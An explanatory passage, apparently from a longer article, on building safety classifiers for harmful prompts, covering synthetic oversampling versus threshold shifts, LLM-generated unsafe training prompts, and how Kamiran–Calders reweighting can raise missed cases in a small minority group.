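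The word "invalid" in the paper's title means that a point lies where the common class is more frequent. Real examples of the rare class failed the new check about as often as the best synthetic ones. The failures come largely from overlap between the classes, so they don't show that the synthetic points are unrealistic.

Hassanat and colleagues tested whether synthetic examples were more useful than three simple alternatives: leaving the data alone, weighting the classes, and moving the decision threshold. They measured performance by F1, which combines precision and recall. Synthetic examples had no statistically significant advantage over the best simple alternative in any of 17 comparisons. They often raised F1 at the default threshold, by a median of 0.06, but hardly changed how well the classifier ranked examples. A developer could get much the same improvement by moving the threshold,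 usually with less harm to the accuracy of the predicted probabilities.

None of Hassanat and colleagues' data were safety prompts, and language models can write a new harmful prompt instead of averaging two old ones. Chu and colleagues used a model with its safeguards removed to rewrite safe Taiwanese prompts as unsafe ones, and added 633 of them after people had checked the results. In balanced training, the synthetic prompts reduced false alarms from nine to five, but the classifier missed two more unsafe prompts. Its ranking of prompts hardly changed, so the effect resembles a threshold shift, although the training set also doubled in size. Hassanat and colleagues accept that a generator could help if it adds knowledge missing from the original data, as a language model might.

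### Weights that move errors onto a small group

Some developers weight training data to make a classifier fairer. A common method, by Kamiran and Calders, gives each example in group g with outcome y the weight

w = P(g) P(y) / P(g, y).

These are importance weights for a population in which the outcome is equally common in every group. If the outcome rate differs between real groups, training with these weights fits the classifier to a population that doesn't match the real one.

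*Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez et al., 2026) reports 3,000 simulations of the effects of reweighting, designed with health care in mind. In one case, a minority made up 20% of the data and 13.5% of its members had a condition, compared with 10% of the majority, for an overall rate of 10.7%. The weights were 0.107/0.135 = 0.79 for minority members with the condition and 1.07 for majority members with it. Although these weights are mild, reweighting raised the share of minority cases that the classifier missed from 30.7% to 36.8%, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members of the group.

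The weights narrowed the gap between the groups' miss rates, but about three quarters of that change came from missing more cases in the minority, and the rest from missing fewer in the majority. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points, so an evaluator who looked only at accuracy or at the gap between groups would not have noticed the additional misses in the minority.

Small groups suffer more because the weights move each group's predictions towards the overall rate, which is always closer to the majority's. In a logistic regression that knows each person's group, the log-odds for group g change by

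logit P(y = 1) − logit P(y = 1 | g), where logit p = log[p/(1 − p)].

The change was −0.26 for the minority above. When the group with the higher rate was the majority, the change was −0.07 and the share of missed cases rose by only 2.0 points. In a higher-rate minority, the share of missed cases rose by 3.9 to 6.2 points across all six types of classifier that Ionescu and colleagues tried.

The simulation used accurate labels and no text, so applying its results to safety classifiers is an inference. If speakers of a minority language really send harmful prompts more often, these weights would probably make a classifier miss more of those prompts. The same weights could correct a false association if the higher rate came only from data collection. The developer can't tell which is true from the training data, and so needs a labelled sample of traffic from each language. The method also works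 only if every group has examples of both classes. It could not have corrected HaloGuard's early training data, which contained no harmless translations to weight more heavily.
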